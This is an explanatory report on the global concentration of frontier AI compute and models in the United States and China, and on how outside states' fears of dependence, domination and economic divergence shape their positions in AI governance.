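# Why countries outside the AI race fear being left behind, and how this shapes global AI governance

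## The countries outside the frontier

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks in many fields. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of them. The governments of the other 191 UN member states, the "outside states", must decide how to use, buy and regulate a technology built mostly abroad. Many of their leaders worry that AI will leave their countries poorer or at the mercy of others, and this worry shapes what they ask for in negotiations over AI.

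The worry has only recently become a subject for diplomacy. Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026) reports that when Khalilur Rahman, the president of the UN General Assembly, closed its annual general debate on 28 September 2026, he said that 128 of the 194 speakers had raised AI, up from five four years earlier, and that fewer had raised climate change or human rights. The count doesn't distinguish praise from alarm, and some of the increase was inevitable because the earlier debate came just before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. But speakers that week voiced concern as well as enthusiasm. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports that Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere".

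### How a country gets hold of AI

The scarcest ingredient of frontier AI is compute, the computing power that comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) uses a cluster of 100,000 chips as the working unit for 2026. Such a cluster costs three to five billion dollars and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity.

AI needs compute for training, which builds a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Estimates collected by Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of training a 2026 frontier model in the hundreds of millions of dollars. By contrast, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had the best public models try to break into a simulated company network, a full attempt cost about £65. A government that cannot train a frontier model can usually still pay to use one.

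A country without its own frontier model can use one through an API. The model stays on its owner's machines and the customer sends requests over the internet, so the owner can end the service. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used one came back only on 1 July.

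The other way is an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download and run on their own machines. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented in July 2026, is a large example, with 2.8 trillion parameters. No supplier can recall a downloaded copy. Even so, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) rates the control that outsiders get from open weights as only "medium", compared with "none" for proprietary models. Control is limited, according to Cai and Guan (2026) in *The Differentiated Global South*, because developers seldom disclose the training data, so a government can adapt the model but cannot properly audit it, and because the government still needs chips and engineers to run it. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights alone fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far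 more than any single chip holds.

### Six kinds of outside state

Woodward and Rogoyski divide the world into producer states and dependent states. They describe the dependent states as "everyone else, to varying degrees", and some of these states are much more dependent than others.

The rich allies of the United States, such as Britain, Germany, France, Canada and Australia, have money, strong universities and large markets. Two of them have companies that train their own general-purpose models, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. But they lack a developer at the frontier and the chips to support one. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 processors each, all imported, while a single American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, already runs some 550,000. Most of these governments also lack the technical staff to assess a frontier model. Their greatest fear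 is losing access. After the June cut-off, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight.

A few rich states hold something the frontier developers cannot do without. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns, and Taiwan's TSMC makes the most advanced chips. Each has at least 80% of the world market for its step, by the UN panel's figures. South Korean firms lead in the fast memory that sits beside AI chips, and Japanese firms supply materials and equipment. This is real bargaining power, though narrower than it looks. As *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out, control of one bottleneck does not end dependence elsewhere, and Taiwan's foundries themselves need foreign equipment, software, materials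 and customers. None of the four has a frontier developer. Their worst case is probably a squeeze, in which Washington or Beijing dictates whom they may sell to. (Taiwan also has a graver worry about China, much older than AI.)

The Gulf investors have capital and cheap energy. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, produced the open-weight Falcon models, and agreed a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN plans 2,200 megawatts of data centres. The chips and much of the expertise are American, and the Emirates accepted US export conditions and limits on cooperation with China to get them. Wealth has helped the Gulf investors get access ahead of most other countries, so the main thing they have to fear is a change in US policy.

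India and Brazil can offer hundreds of millions of users, many engineers and a voice in every important forum. India also has state-built digital services on which AI products can run, and government-supported models such as Sarvam, trained on Indian languages. Neither country has the chips or the private capital to compete at the frontier. *Sovereign AI* (2025) therefore treats sovereignty for economies like India's as managing interdependence, which means choosing which foreign inputs to accept and which to control. It contrasts this with the state-led Gulf approach. Such countries most fear becoming a market for other people's products. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) describe how foreign companies use their technological lead to dominate local markets before local firms can grow.

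Low-income countries often lack basic digital infrastructure. They have young populations and fast-growing mobile markets, but only about 27% of their people are online, compared with 93% in high-income countries. Rwanda adopted Africa's first dedicated AI policy in 2023 but has only about three data centres. These governments mostly fear missing the benefits of AI. Cai and Guan observe that crop warnings, public health and schooling tend to matter more to them than catastrophic risks from frontier models, a difference in priorities that comes up whenever they negotiate with richer states.

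Small island states have the least to bargain with, beyond a vote at the UN and, in some cases, a strong voice on climate. In Fiji, about three-quarters of people are online, but the government has no separate AI strategy. The country uses AI mainly for disaster warning, climate adaptation and public health, largely with support from UN agencies and regional programmes. States like Fiji lack an AI industry and specialists who could negotiate with a cloud company as equals. They particularly fear being locked into foreign technology, foreign capital and rules copied from abroad, with no affordable way out.

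### A typology of the developing countries

Cai and Guan, of Fudan University in Shanghai, have made the most systematic attempt to classify the developing countries in this group. They assess each state's capability, based on its infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions, and what it wants from AI governance. Their capability scale stops at "medium-high" because they find that virtually no developing country is close to the United States or China in all these areas. They combine capability and goals to define four main types of state.

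| Type | Capability | Examples | Usual approach | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Low to medium | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, Ghana | Treat AI as a tool for farming, health, education and public services | Strategies with no budget or compute behind them |
| Rule-balancing | Medium | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore | Flexible, non-binding rules agreed through the regional body ASEAN | Weak enforcement |
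| Sovereignty-shaping | Medium-high | India, Brazil, UAE, Saudi Arabia | Build infrastructure and write rules of their own | National ambition at odds with the claim to speak for the South |
| External-embedding | Weak | Fiji, most Pacific and Caribbean states | Adopt templates from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies | Lock-in to foreign technology, capital and rules |

The scheme helps explain why these states want different things, but it is less reliable as a measure of capability. Cai and Guan place Uruguay in the weakest type, although it ranks 55th in the index of government AI readiness they use, ahead of South Africa (65th) and Mexico (77th), which are in the strongest. They call Uruguay a borderline case and point to its few data centres, but the sorting also seems to depend a good deal on size and diplomatic ambition. Indonesia has 198 data centres and the Emirates 57, but these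 counts are also a poor guide to capability because they don't show how many AI chips the centres contain. The scheme covers only about 22 countries and regions out of more than 150 developing economies, and Cai and Guan describe the types as archetypes that a country may leave within a few years.

### Three disputed labels

Writers on AI use three broader labels for groups of outside states, and each picks out a different set of countries.

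The term "middle power" comes from international relations, where scholars have never agreed whether to define it by military and economic weight, regional influence, conduct in international bodies or a state's own description of itself. Writers on AI have often limited it to the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, object that this leaves out places whose rules matter for other reasons. Kenya and Nigeria, for instance, are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the paper's sample. The paper defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models. Its twenty cases range from France, Japan and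 the European Union to Peru, Kenya and South Africa, and each must govern models built by companies "it cannot license or tax".

Schwab and colleagues decide which countries host a frontier developer by using the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). By their estimates, Mistral and Cohere fall below it, so France and Canada still count as middle powers. The test is clear, but one sufficiently large training run in Paris would take France out of the category while leaving it just as reliant on imported chips. It is safer to define a middle power more loosely, as a country outside the frontier with enough wealth, technology or diplomatic weight to influence AI policy beyond its borders.

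"Global South" usually covers the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Cai and Guan use the term for a shared position away from the core of AI production and rule-making, not for a bloc. They concede that some countries fit badly. Singapore is a high-income economy, and they would rather call the Emirates and Saudi Arabia "capital-driven hub states". China counts itself as part of the South but supplies other countries in the group with cloud services and open-weight models. Grouping it with its customers hides this supplier relationship, which is one of the most important in the debate.

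Okolo and Raji prefer the term "Global Majority", by which they mean countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced social and economic marginalisation, and whose communities others have racialised as ethnic minorities. Their definition is based on history, while Schwab and colleagues focus on countries' present position. It is therefore more useful for explaining why colonialism comes up so readily in this debate, but less useful for predicting what a government can do about AI today. India and Kenya are middle powers and belong to both the Global South and the Global Majority. Germany is only a middle power, and Fiji belongs only to the Global South and the Global Majority.

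### Four fears that need separating

The fears, like the labels, are easy to conflate. In a single paragraph, Okolo and Raji move from dependency to "technological colonialism" to a widening economic gap. There are at least four different complaints, and a country can have one without the others.

The simplest fear is lower income. AI may reduce a country's earnings, or the country may keep growing while others grow much faster. Dependence is reliance on a foreign supplier that could withdraw or change a service the country cannot quickly replace. Exploitation is taking unfair advantage of another's weak position. It can occur even in a deal that leaves both sides better off, as when someone with no other offer accepts a very low wage. Domination is being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if they never use it.

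Taiwan's dependence on the Netherlands comes largely without poverty, unfair terms or domination. TSMC cannot make its most advanced chips without ASML's machines and could not replace them for years. The arrangement does not make Taiwan poorer, since its most valuable industry relies on those machines. Taiwan is also not an obvious victim of unfair terms, because TSMC is one of ASML's largest customers and has the bargaining power that brings. TSMC's importance as a customer also limits domination, because a cut-off would badly hurt the side that imposed it, though a government could still order one.

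The American allies that lost Anthropic's models in June 2026 are a harder case. They were dependent but not poor, and Washington did not use the cut-off to extract unfair terms from them. They may still have been dominated. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Washington acted without published criteria and, at first, without exemptions for allies, which comes close to a power to interfere at will. Published rules, with notice and a right of appeal, would have made the allies less dominated, though no less dependent.

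A foreign AI company could do little damage by withdrawing its service from a country where three-quarters of the population is offline, because hardly anyone there uses it. The country may still fall further behind in income every year, and a second supplier or a fairer contract would do little to prevent that while most of its people cannot get online.

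## Why frontier AI is concentrated in two countries

A frontier model is expensive to build but cheap to supply to each additional customer. Industries with costs like these, such as search engines and operating systems, usually end up with a few very large companies. Several other factors also favor concentration in AI.

### How scale feeds on itself

A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive training run so far at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the 2023 record. If a run costs $500 million, a company with a billion users has to recover 50 cents from each, while one with ten million has to recover $50. The smaller company must charge more, lose money or train a weaker model.

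That estimate understates the barrier because it covers only the part of the hardware's working life that the training run uses, while someone has to own the whole cluster. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the capital cost of SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, at $35.8 billion. The site uses fewer, newer chips to provide the computing capacity of about 1.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that led the market in 2023. A developer can rent capacity instead, as Anthropic does at Colossus 2, but only from someone who has already built a cluster on this scale.

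Frontier AI also needs a lot of electricity. Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts of capacity for its computers alone, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The same ranking lists an Amazon site used by Anthropic at 1,037 megawatts.

The record for computing capacity at a single site has also doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks these sites with satellite images and company disclosures. The fastest builders go from empty land to a working site in a little under two years. If the trend holds, a country that starts building a copy of today's largest site now will open it in two years with less than a tenth of the record capacity at that time.

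Revenue from one model helps pay for the next. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by August 2026. The big cloud companies can also draw on older businesses such as advertising and online retail. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion on capital investments in 2025, and Quartz (2026) cites a projection of $600 to $700 billion for 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by those four and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point, they must use savings or raise money from investors, which is easier in New York than almost anywhere else.

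Skilled people and compute attract each other. For *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins interviewed ten experts from cloud companies, research and policy about why the best chips were in the United States. One explanation was that the first large group of companies and researchers training big models formed there, so the cloud companies put their most powerful chips there too. Developers elsewhere could usually send their training jobs to American data centres with little loss of performance, so growing demand abroad did not necessarily lead companies to build data centres there. An engineer who wants to work on the largest models still has to join one of the few organisations that can train them.

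Finally, developers now use their AI models to help build the next ones. The United Nations panel lists access to frontier models as an increasingly important input, alongside compute, data and engineers. A developer can use its newest model for research months before any customer can use it. If this advantage is large, it may be the hardest for latecomers to overcome, because they can't buy access to an unreleased model the way they can buy chips.

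This explains the American lead better than it explains China's position. China started later and has worse chips, but it has a huge home market, which its own cloud companies serve, and a government willing to support domestic suppliers. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that US controls on exporting the most advanced AI chips to China have created enormous demand there for Huawei's chips. Europe is rich enough to have followed the same path, but it had little reason to while American suppliers were available.

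### Who makes the chips

Companies in several countries help make an AI chip. Nvidia designs it, and TSMC manufactures it using ASML's machines. Memory companies supply high-bandwidth memory, which delivers the model's parameters to the processor fast enough to avoid delays in computation. A cloud company installs thousands of finished chips in a data centre and rents them to developers.

| Link | Leading companies | Home | Share of world market |
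|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | One company, 80% or more |
| Manufacture of advanced chips | TSMC | Taiwan | One company, 80% or more |
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia | United States | One company, 80% or more |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Top three, over 60% |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States | Top three, over 60% |
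| Models sold through an API | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | United States | Top three, over 60% |

The market shares come from the UN panel. A single company dominates each of three links in the AI chip supply chain, and two of those links are held by countries outside the United States and China. These countries also hold most of the memory chip market. But the chips made in Taiwan go to buyers who can afford them in bulk, and those buyers are mostly American.

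China depends on these links as well. Epoch AI identifies memory as the main limit on Huawei's chip production. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly half a percent of Nvidia's. Epoch expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte to widen to nine times, which would leave Huawei's output at only about 1% of Nvidia's.

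The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that even if Huawei's output rose a hundredfold by 2027, it would still be less than half of Nvidia's. The Council uses this comparison to argue for keeping the export controls, but its figures are consistent with Epoch's. It also calculates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

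Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has 170 megawatts of power for the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That is about two and a half times as much power per unit of computing as Colossus 2 has. China ranks second in compute, far behind the United States, but is much closer in models.

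### What the headline figures count

According to the UN panel's report of July 2026, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and everyone else had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13.

The first set of figures covers only known systems and probably comes from the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which also covers about 500 systems. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports roughly the same shares from that dataset. The dataset relies on public information, and the 2025 paper estimates that it captures only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. There is some reason to think the missing capacity is distributed differently between countries. An expert interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues argued that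 any restricted chips smuggled into China were probably going into private clusters, where they would attract less attention. China's true share could therefore be higher than 15%, but only an enormous hidden stock would change the ranking, given how few chips Huawei can make.

The compute shares are also based on where the machines are, not who owns or uses them. A cluster that an American company builds in the Gulf adds to the Gulf's share, even though the company may decide what runs on it.

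The count of notable models has a different weakness. It gives a modest specialised model the same weight as the most capable system in the world. China produced a third of the notable models with perhaps 15% of the compute, which might mean that its developers are unusually efficient or that their models are smaller, but the count doesn't show which. Similarly, not all 13 notable models from the rest of the world compete at the frontier.

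### Compute North, Compute South and Compute Desert

Governments that want to regulate AI through compute need some of it on their own territory. A country that hosts training chips could, for instance, require an audit before a developer starts a training run. Lehdonvirta and colleagues therefore examined which countries host such chips, and their labels for these groups of countries have become part of the debate.

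A survey in October 2023 covered six cloud companies, three American (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). It used their websites to list every "cloud region", a group of linked data centres around a city, and the Nvidia chips customers could rent there. The six companies had 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered AI chips, and 49 of the 101 were in the United States and China.

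They then sorted countries by the best chip on offer:

- Compute North had at least one region with Nvidia's A100 or H100, the chips then best suited to training. It contained 17 places: the United States, China and 15 others, nearly all of them rich.
- Compute South had only the V100, a chip from 2017 that could run finished models but was too slow for serious training. It contained 13 places, including Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa.
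- Compute Desert had no AI chips in any of the six clouds. It contained everywhere else, which by subtraction is about 165 UN member states.

The United States had eight of the nine regions with the H100, then the newest chip. The Netherlands had the ninth.

The method has some odd results. Taiwan, which manufactures the chips, was placed in Compute South because its single region offered only V100s. Finland was placed in the Desert, although it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with almost 12,000 AI processors, because the researchers counted only commercial clouds. They also left out Google's own chips and could not determine how many chips each region held. The experts they interviewed expected American regions to have more chips of any given type, so a better count would probably have shown even more concentration.

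The 2023 map is now largely out of date. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), by the same researchers, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, repeated the count and added three European cloud companies. It found AI chips in 132 regions across 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware suitable for training, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Some of the increase reflects the wider search. In South America, the first count had found AI chips in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru, but the second found them only in Brazil, perhaps because the other countries' chips had become too old to rent or to count. South Africa was still the only African country on the list.

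The second study's main advance was to separate location from ownership. The European Union hosted 27 of the 132 regions, the United States 26 and China 22. But American companies operated 87 of them, Chinese companies 39 and European companies only six, as The Decoder reports. Hawkins and colleagues add a third level, the nationality of the company that designed the chips. Nvidia's dominance leaves very few countries with any claim to independence at that level.

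Cloud companies have expanded since then, especially in the Middle East. S&P Global (2026) counted 16 cloud regions in five countries there in February 2026, up from seven in 2021, and reported that Oracle planned one in Kenya and two in Morocco. But a cloud region does not necessarily contain AI chips. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, now runs an automated version of the census that queries the cloud companies' systems directly. The queries still do not show how many chips each location has, and the top category includes both Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, and its latest chips. A country can therefore be classed as able to train AI even if it is far from able to train a frontier model.

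### One cluster in Kenya

Kenya is a middle-income country with one of Africa's more active technology industries. Its government planned to spend about 4.3 trillion shillings (roughly $33 billion) in the 2025/26 financial year, which is less than the cost of xAI's Colossus 2 data center.

A data centre lasts for years, so its yearly cost is a fairer comparison with a country's annual budget than its full price. Epoch AI estimates that a large American AI data centre costs about $8.5 million a year per megawatt, with the price of the chips and buildings spread over their useful lives. For 946 megawatts, that comes to $8 billion a year, about a quarter of Kenya's budget. If the chips become obsolete after only three years, the yearly cost rises to about $12 billion.

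Electricity would be just as hard to provide. A Kenyan Colossus 2 would use about 6.7 terawatt-hours a year, while Kenya's whole grid supplies around 14. This estimate uses Epoch's assumptions that cooling and other overheads add 14% to the computers' power needs and that a site runs at 71% of capacity on average. At full load, the site would need nearly half as much power as Kenya's current peak demand of roughly 2,300 megawatts. The electricity bill would be modest, at about $560 million a year at American industrial prices, but Kenya would struggle to generate the power without taking it from homes and factories.

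If such a site were built in Kenya, a private company would build it, so the treasury would not have to pay. But a private investor would want customers, cheap finance and a reliable grid, which are all easier to find elsewhere. The IFC, the World Bank's arm for private investment, estimates that data-centre investment across all emerging markets peaked at about $31 billion in 2024. A single site in Memphis cost more, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same items.

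Kenya could more plausibly afford a 100,000-chip cluster, the unit Woodward and Rogoyski use, which would cost three to five billion dollars. The cluster would be a serious national asset, but it would have only about a fifth as many chips as Colossus 2 has today.

### The case that the gap is closing

Almost all of this applies to training the best model in the world. A country that would be content with last year's best model is in a very different position, because the price of any given level of ability falls fast. Gomes cites a Stanford University estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

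In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. A ministry that wants to summarise documents or answer farmers' questions may not need a larger model.

Open-weight models bring much of this within reach of anyone with suitable hardware, and they are not far behind closed models. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of ability and measures how long the best open-weight models take to match the scores of closed models. The lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. This estimate is rough because the scores are uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored about 152, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153, November 2025). But its margin of error ran from 148 to 159, so it could be behind GPT-5 or level with the best closed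 models of that spring.

The lag between open-weight models and the frontier varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months for a visual test based on assembling furniture. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

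Test scores may not capture the real difference. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores, in ways benchmarks miss. Cloutier and colleagues are more impressed by the recent releases. They say nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that caused a stir in January 2025, for valuable work, but they judge that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Both views can be right if open models are now good enough for much paid work but still less dependable on unfamiliar problems.

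For outside states, this evidence weakens the fear of having no access to capable AI, but open-weight models do much less to spread the ability to build it. The strongest open-weight models in Epoch's data come from Chinese companies, so a short lag mostly shows how close China is to the United States. A government can use Kimi without paying to train it only because Moonshot paid, and Moonshot may not always do so. Interconnects predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will be the first to run into funding difficulties, possibly before the end of 2026. Gomes adds that being able to run a foreign model cheaply does not give a country the ability to train one for its own language and institutions.

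### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

Chinese companies have stayed close to their American rivals with far less compute, and Americans and Chinese disagree about how. One method is distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This gives the developer some of the results of expensive research without repeating it. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competitors.

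In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). An unnamed US official quoted by Reuters said Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

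Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about one-eleventh of the computing operations that OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet the model scored only two points lower. Moonshot's engineers may have found better methods, or they may have learned from stronger models that others had already trained. The public figures are consistent with either explanation, because an estimate of training compute leaves out the compute used to build the stronger model.

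The answer also matters to countries other than China. Better methods tend to spread through published papers and engineers who change jobs, and a well-run laboratory in India or France could adopt them. Distillation is also cheap, but it requires a stronger model whose owner fails to prevent the copying. A country that relied on it could stay a few months behind the leaders as long as they kept selling access, but would have no obvious way to overtake them.

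## How AI could widen the income gap between countries

A country that will never train a frontier model can still rent or download one. Whether that makes it richer depends on the later stages of what the United Nations panel describes as a five-stage chain: technology, access, adoption, diffusion and economic outcomes. Technology determines what AI could do, and access determines who could use it, but access alone doesn't raise anyone's income. Adoption happens when a clinic or company changes how it works so that the model does something useful. Diffusion is the spread of those changes between firms, sectors and regions, and it affects a country's productivity and wages.

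### Where poor countries get stuck

The first barrier to AI access is unreliable electricity. *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study of sub-Saharan Africa, reports that about half the region's people lack reliable power. About 35 million people gain connections each year, but population growth offsets all but 5 million of them. Routine outages affect 78% of firms and cost them 8.4% of annual sales on average. Such a firm can use a chatbot when the power is on, but relying on one to handle orders would be risky.

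Only 38% of Africans used the internet in 2024, compared with 68% of people worldwide. Mobile networks cover about 86% of Africa's population, so most people who are offline live within reach of a signal. The cost of data and devices is a major reason they are offline, and smartphones made up only about 55% of the region's mobile connections in 2023.

Adopting AI also requires skills. About 9% of young people in sub-Saharan Africa go on to higher education, compared with 40% worldwide. Across 15 African countries, 9% of 15- to 24-year-olds have basic computer skills, according to a figure cited in Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026).

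Language matters too, and the best evidence comes from two rich countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored 50% on a general knowledge test in Japanese and 70% in English, while GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English on a harder version. Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 34% in Japan and 43% in South Korea, where a new model was also much better at Korean. Both countries already had good power and internet, so the models' improvement in Japanese and Korean is a plausible cause, although Japan's government was also promoting AI. Many African languages have far less digital text for a model to learn from than Japanese or Korean.

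Even an AI tool that works can do little good where institutions are weak. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved patients' sight because an existing care network made sure they got treatment. In a district with no eye surgeon, the same software would still diagnose the disease, but few patients would get treatment.

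Adopting AI also takes money. Firms usually have to pay for data, training and reorganisation before their output rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. A small firm without credit may never reach the point where output rises. Investors put about $2.2 billion of venture capital into African companies in 2024, and 84% of it went to Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa.

### Who uses AI so far

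Microsoft publishes regular estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product. The estimates cover 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (percentage points) | North divided by South |
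|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between the Global North and South as widening, which is true in percentage points. But use grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South over the whole period, so the ratio between them hardly changed. When two groups grow at the same rate from different starting points, the gap in percentage points widens for a while even if the poorer group later catches up. These figures therefore don't show whether the South will catch up.

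The averages also hide large differences between countries. Microsoft's figures imply that about 80% of the world's working-age people live in the South, so its South must include China. A country evidently doesn't need to build AI to use it widely. The United States, home of most frontier developers, ranks only 21st at 33.0%, far behind Singapore at 64.3%. Thailand is at 13.4%, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

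Microsoft also compares AI use with basic digital skills, which it estimates that 70% of people in the North and 48% in the South have. Dividing the share of people who use AI by the share with these skills suggests that about 39% of digitally skilled people in the North used AI in early 2026, and 32% in the South. Most of the gap in AI use would then come from differences in digital skills. However, this result partly follows from Microsoft's method. Microsoft starts with data from Windows computers and adjusts for other devices and for internet access, so its estimates can't independently prove that poor internet access holds back AI use. The estimates are probably least reliable where people go online mainly by phone. They also count someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses it all day.

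### When cheap labour is no longer cheap enough

A country could lose from AI even if world output rises. The most direct way is through trade in services such as call centres, bookkeeping and routine programming, which companies in rich countries buy from countries with lower wages.

This example uses invented numbers. A bank in a rich country needs a million hours of customer service a year. Staff would cost $30 an hour at home and $10 in an outsourcing country, so the bank buys all of it abroad. That supports 500 full-time jobs and brings the outsourcing country $10 million a year in export income. AI can handle 70% of the calls, and people must take the rest.

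| Cost of AI for an hour's worth of calls | Hours the bank needs | Outsourcing jobs | Export income | Paid to the AI supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1 million | 500 | $10 million | $0 |
| $6 | 1 million | 150 | $3 million | $4.2 million |
| $2 | 1 million | 150 | $3 million | $1.4 million |
| $2, with more demand | 3 million | 450 | $9 million | $4.2 million |

At $20, AI is already cheaper than staff in the rich country, but the outsourcing country loses nothing because its wages are lower still. Once the price of AI drops below $10, most of the work can move to AI at once. At $6, the country loses $7 million of exports, of which $4.2 million goes to the AI supplier and the bank saves the other $2.8 million. The workers could keep the routine calls by matching the AI price, but they would have to charge 40% less for those calls, and exports would still fall to $7.2 million.

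The last row shows how the industry might recover. If cheaper service leads the bank to offer three times as much of it, the bank would need 450 people for the difficult calls alone. Demand would have to grow 3.3 times to restore every job. If AI could handle 90% of the calls, demand would have to grow tenfold. Whether the jobs return therefore depends on how much of the work AI can do and how much more service customers want once it is cheaper.

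Software offers some evidence on the second point. Microsoft reports that programmers uploaded code to GitHub, the main site for sharing it, 78% more often in early 2026 than a year before. Yet the number of software developers employed in the United States rose by 8.5% in 2025, to a record of about 2.2 million, which is consistent with growing demand. Indian software companies may not have shared in that growth, since American firms could be using AI to do work they used to buy from abroad.

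Other studies have found conflicting results. The United Nations panel cites a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but also Danish data showing almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel warns that research on AI's economic effects comes mostly from rich countries. Anyone assessing the effects on call centres in the Philippines or software exporters in India must therefore still rely largely on analogies with those countries.

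The poorest countries have less of this work to lose. Schindler and colleagues write that for Africa as a whole, "the main risk is not disruption but irrelevance". They classify about 77% of African jobs as having low exposure to AI, compared with around 45% in Europe. They consider about 13% of African jobs at significant risk of replacement and almost 10% likely to benefit.

### Profits and taxes

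Profits from AI services sold abroad could also widen the income gap. Suppose a Kenyan insurer saves $100,000 a year by using an American model and pays $40,000 for it. Kenya is $60,000 better off, but the United States also gains, and it gains again from every other foreign customer. The gap can therefore widen even though both countries benefit. Kenya can be worse off overall if the American service replaces a local software company and Kenyan customers save less than the company's Kenyan workers and owners lose in wages and profits.

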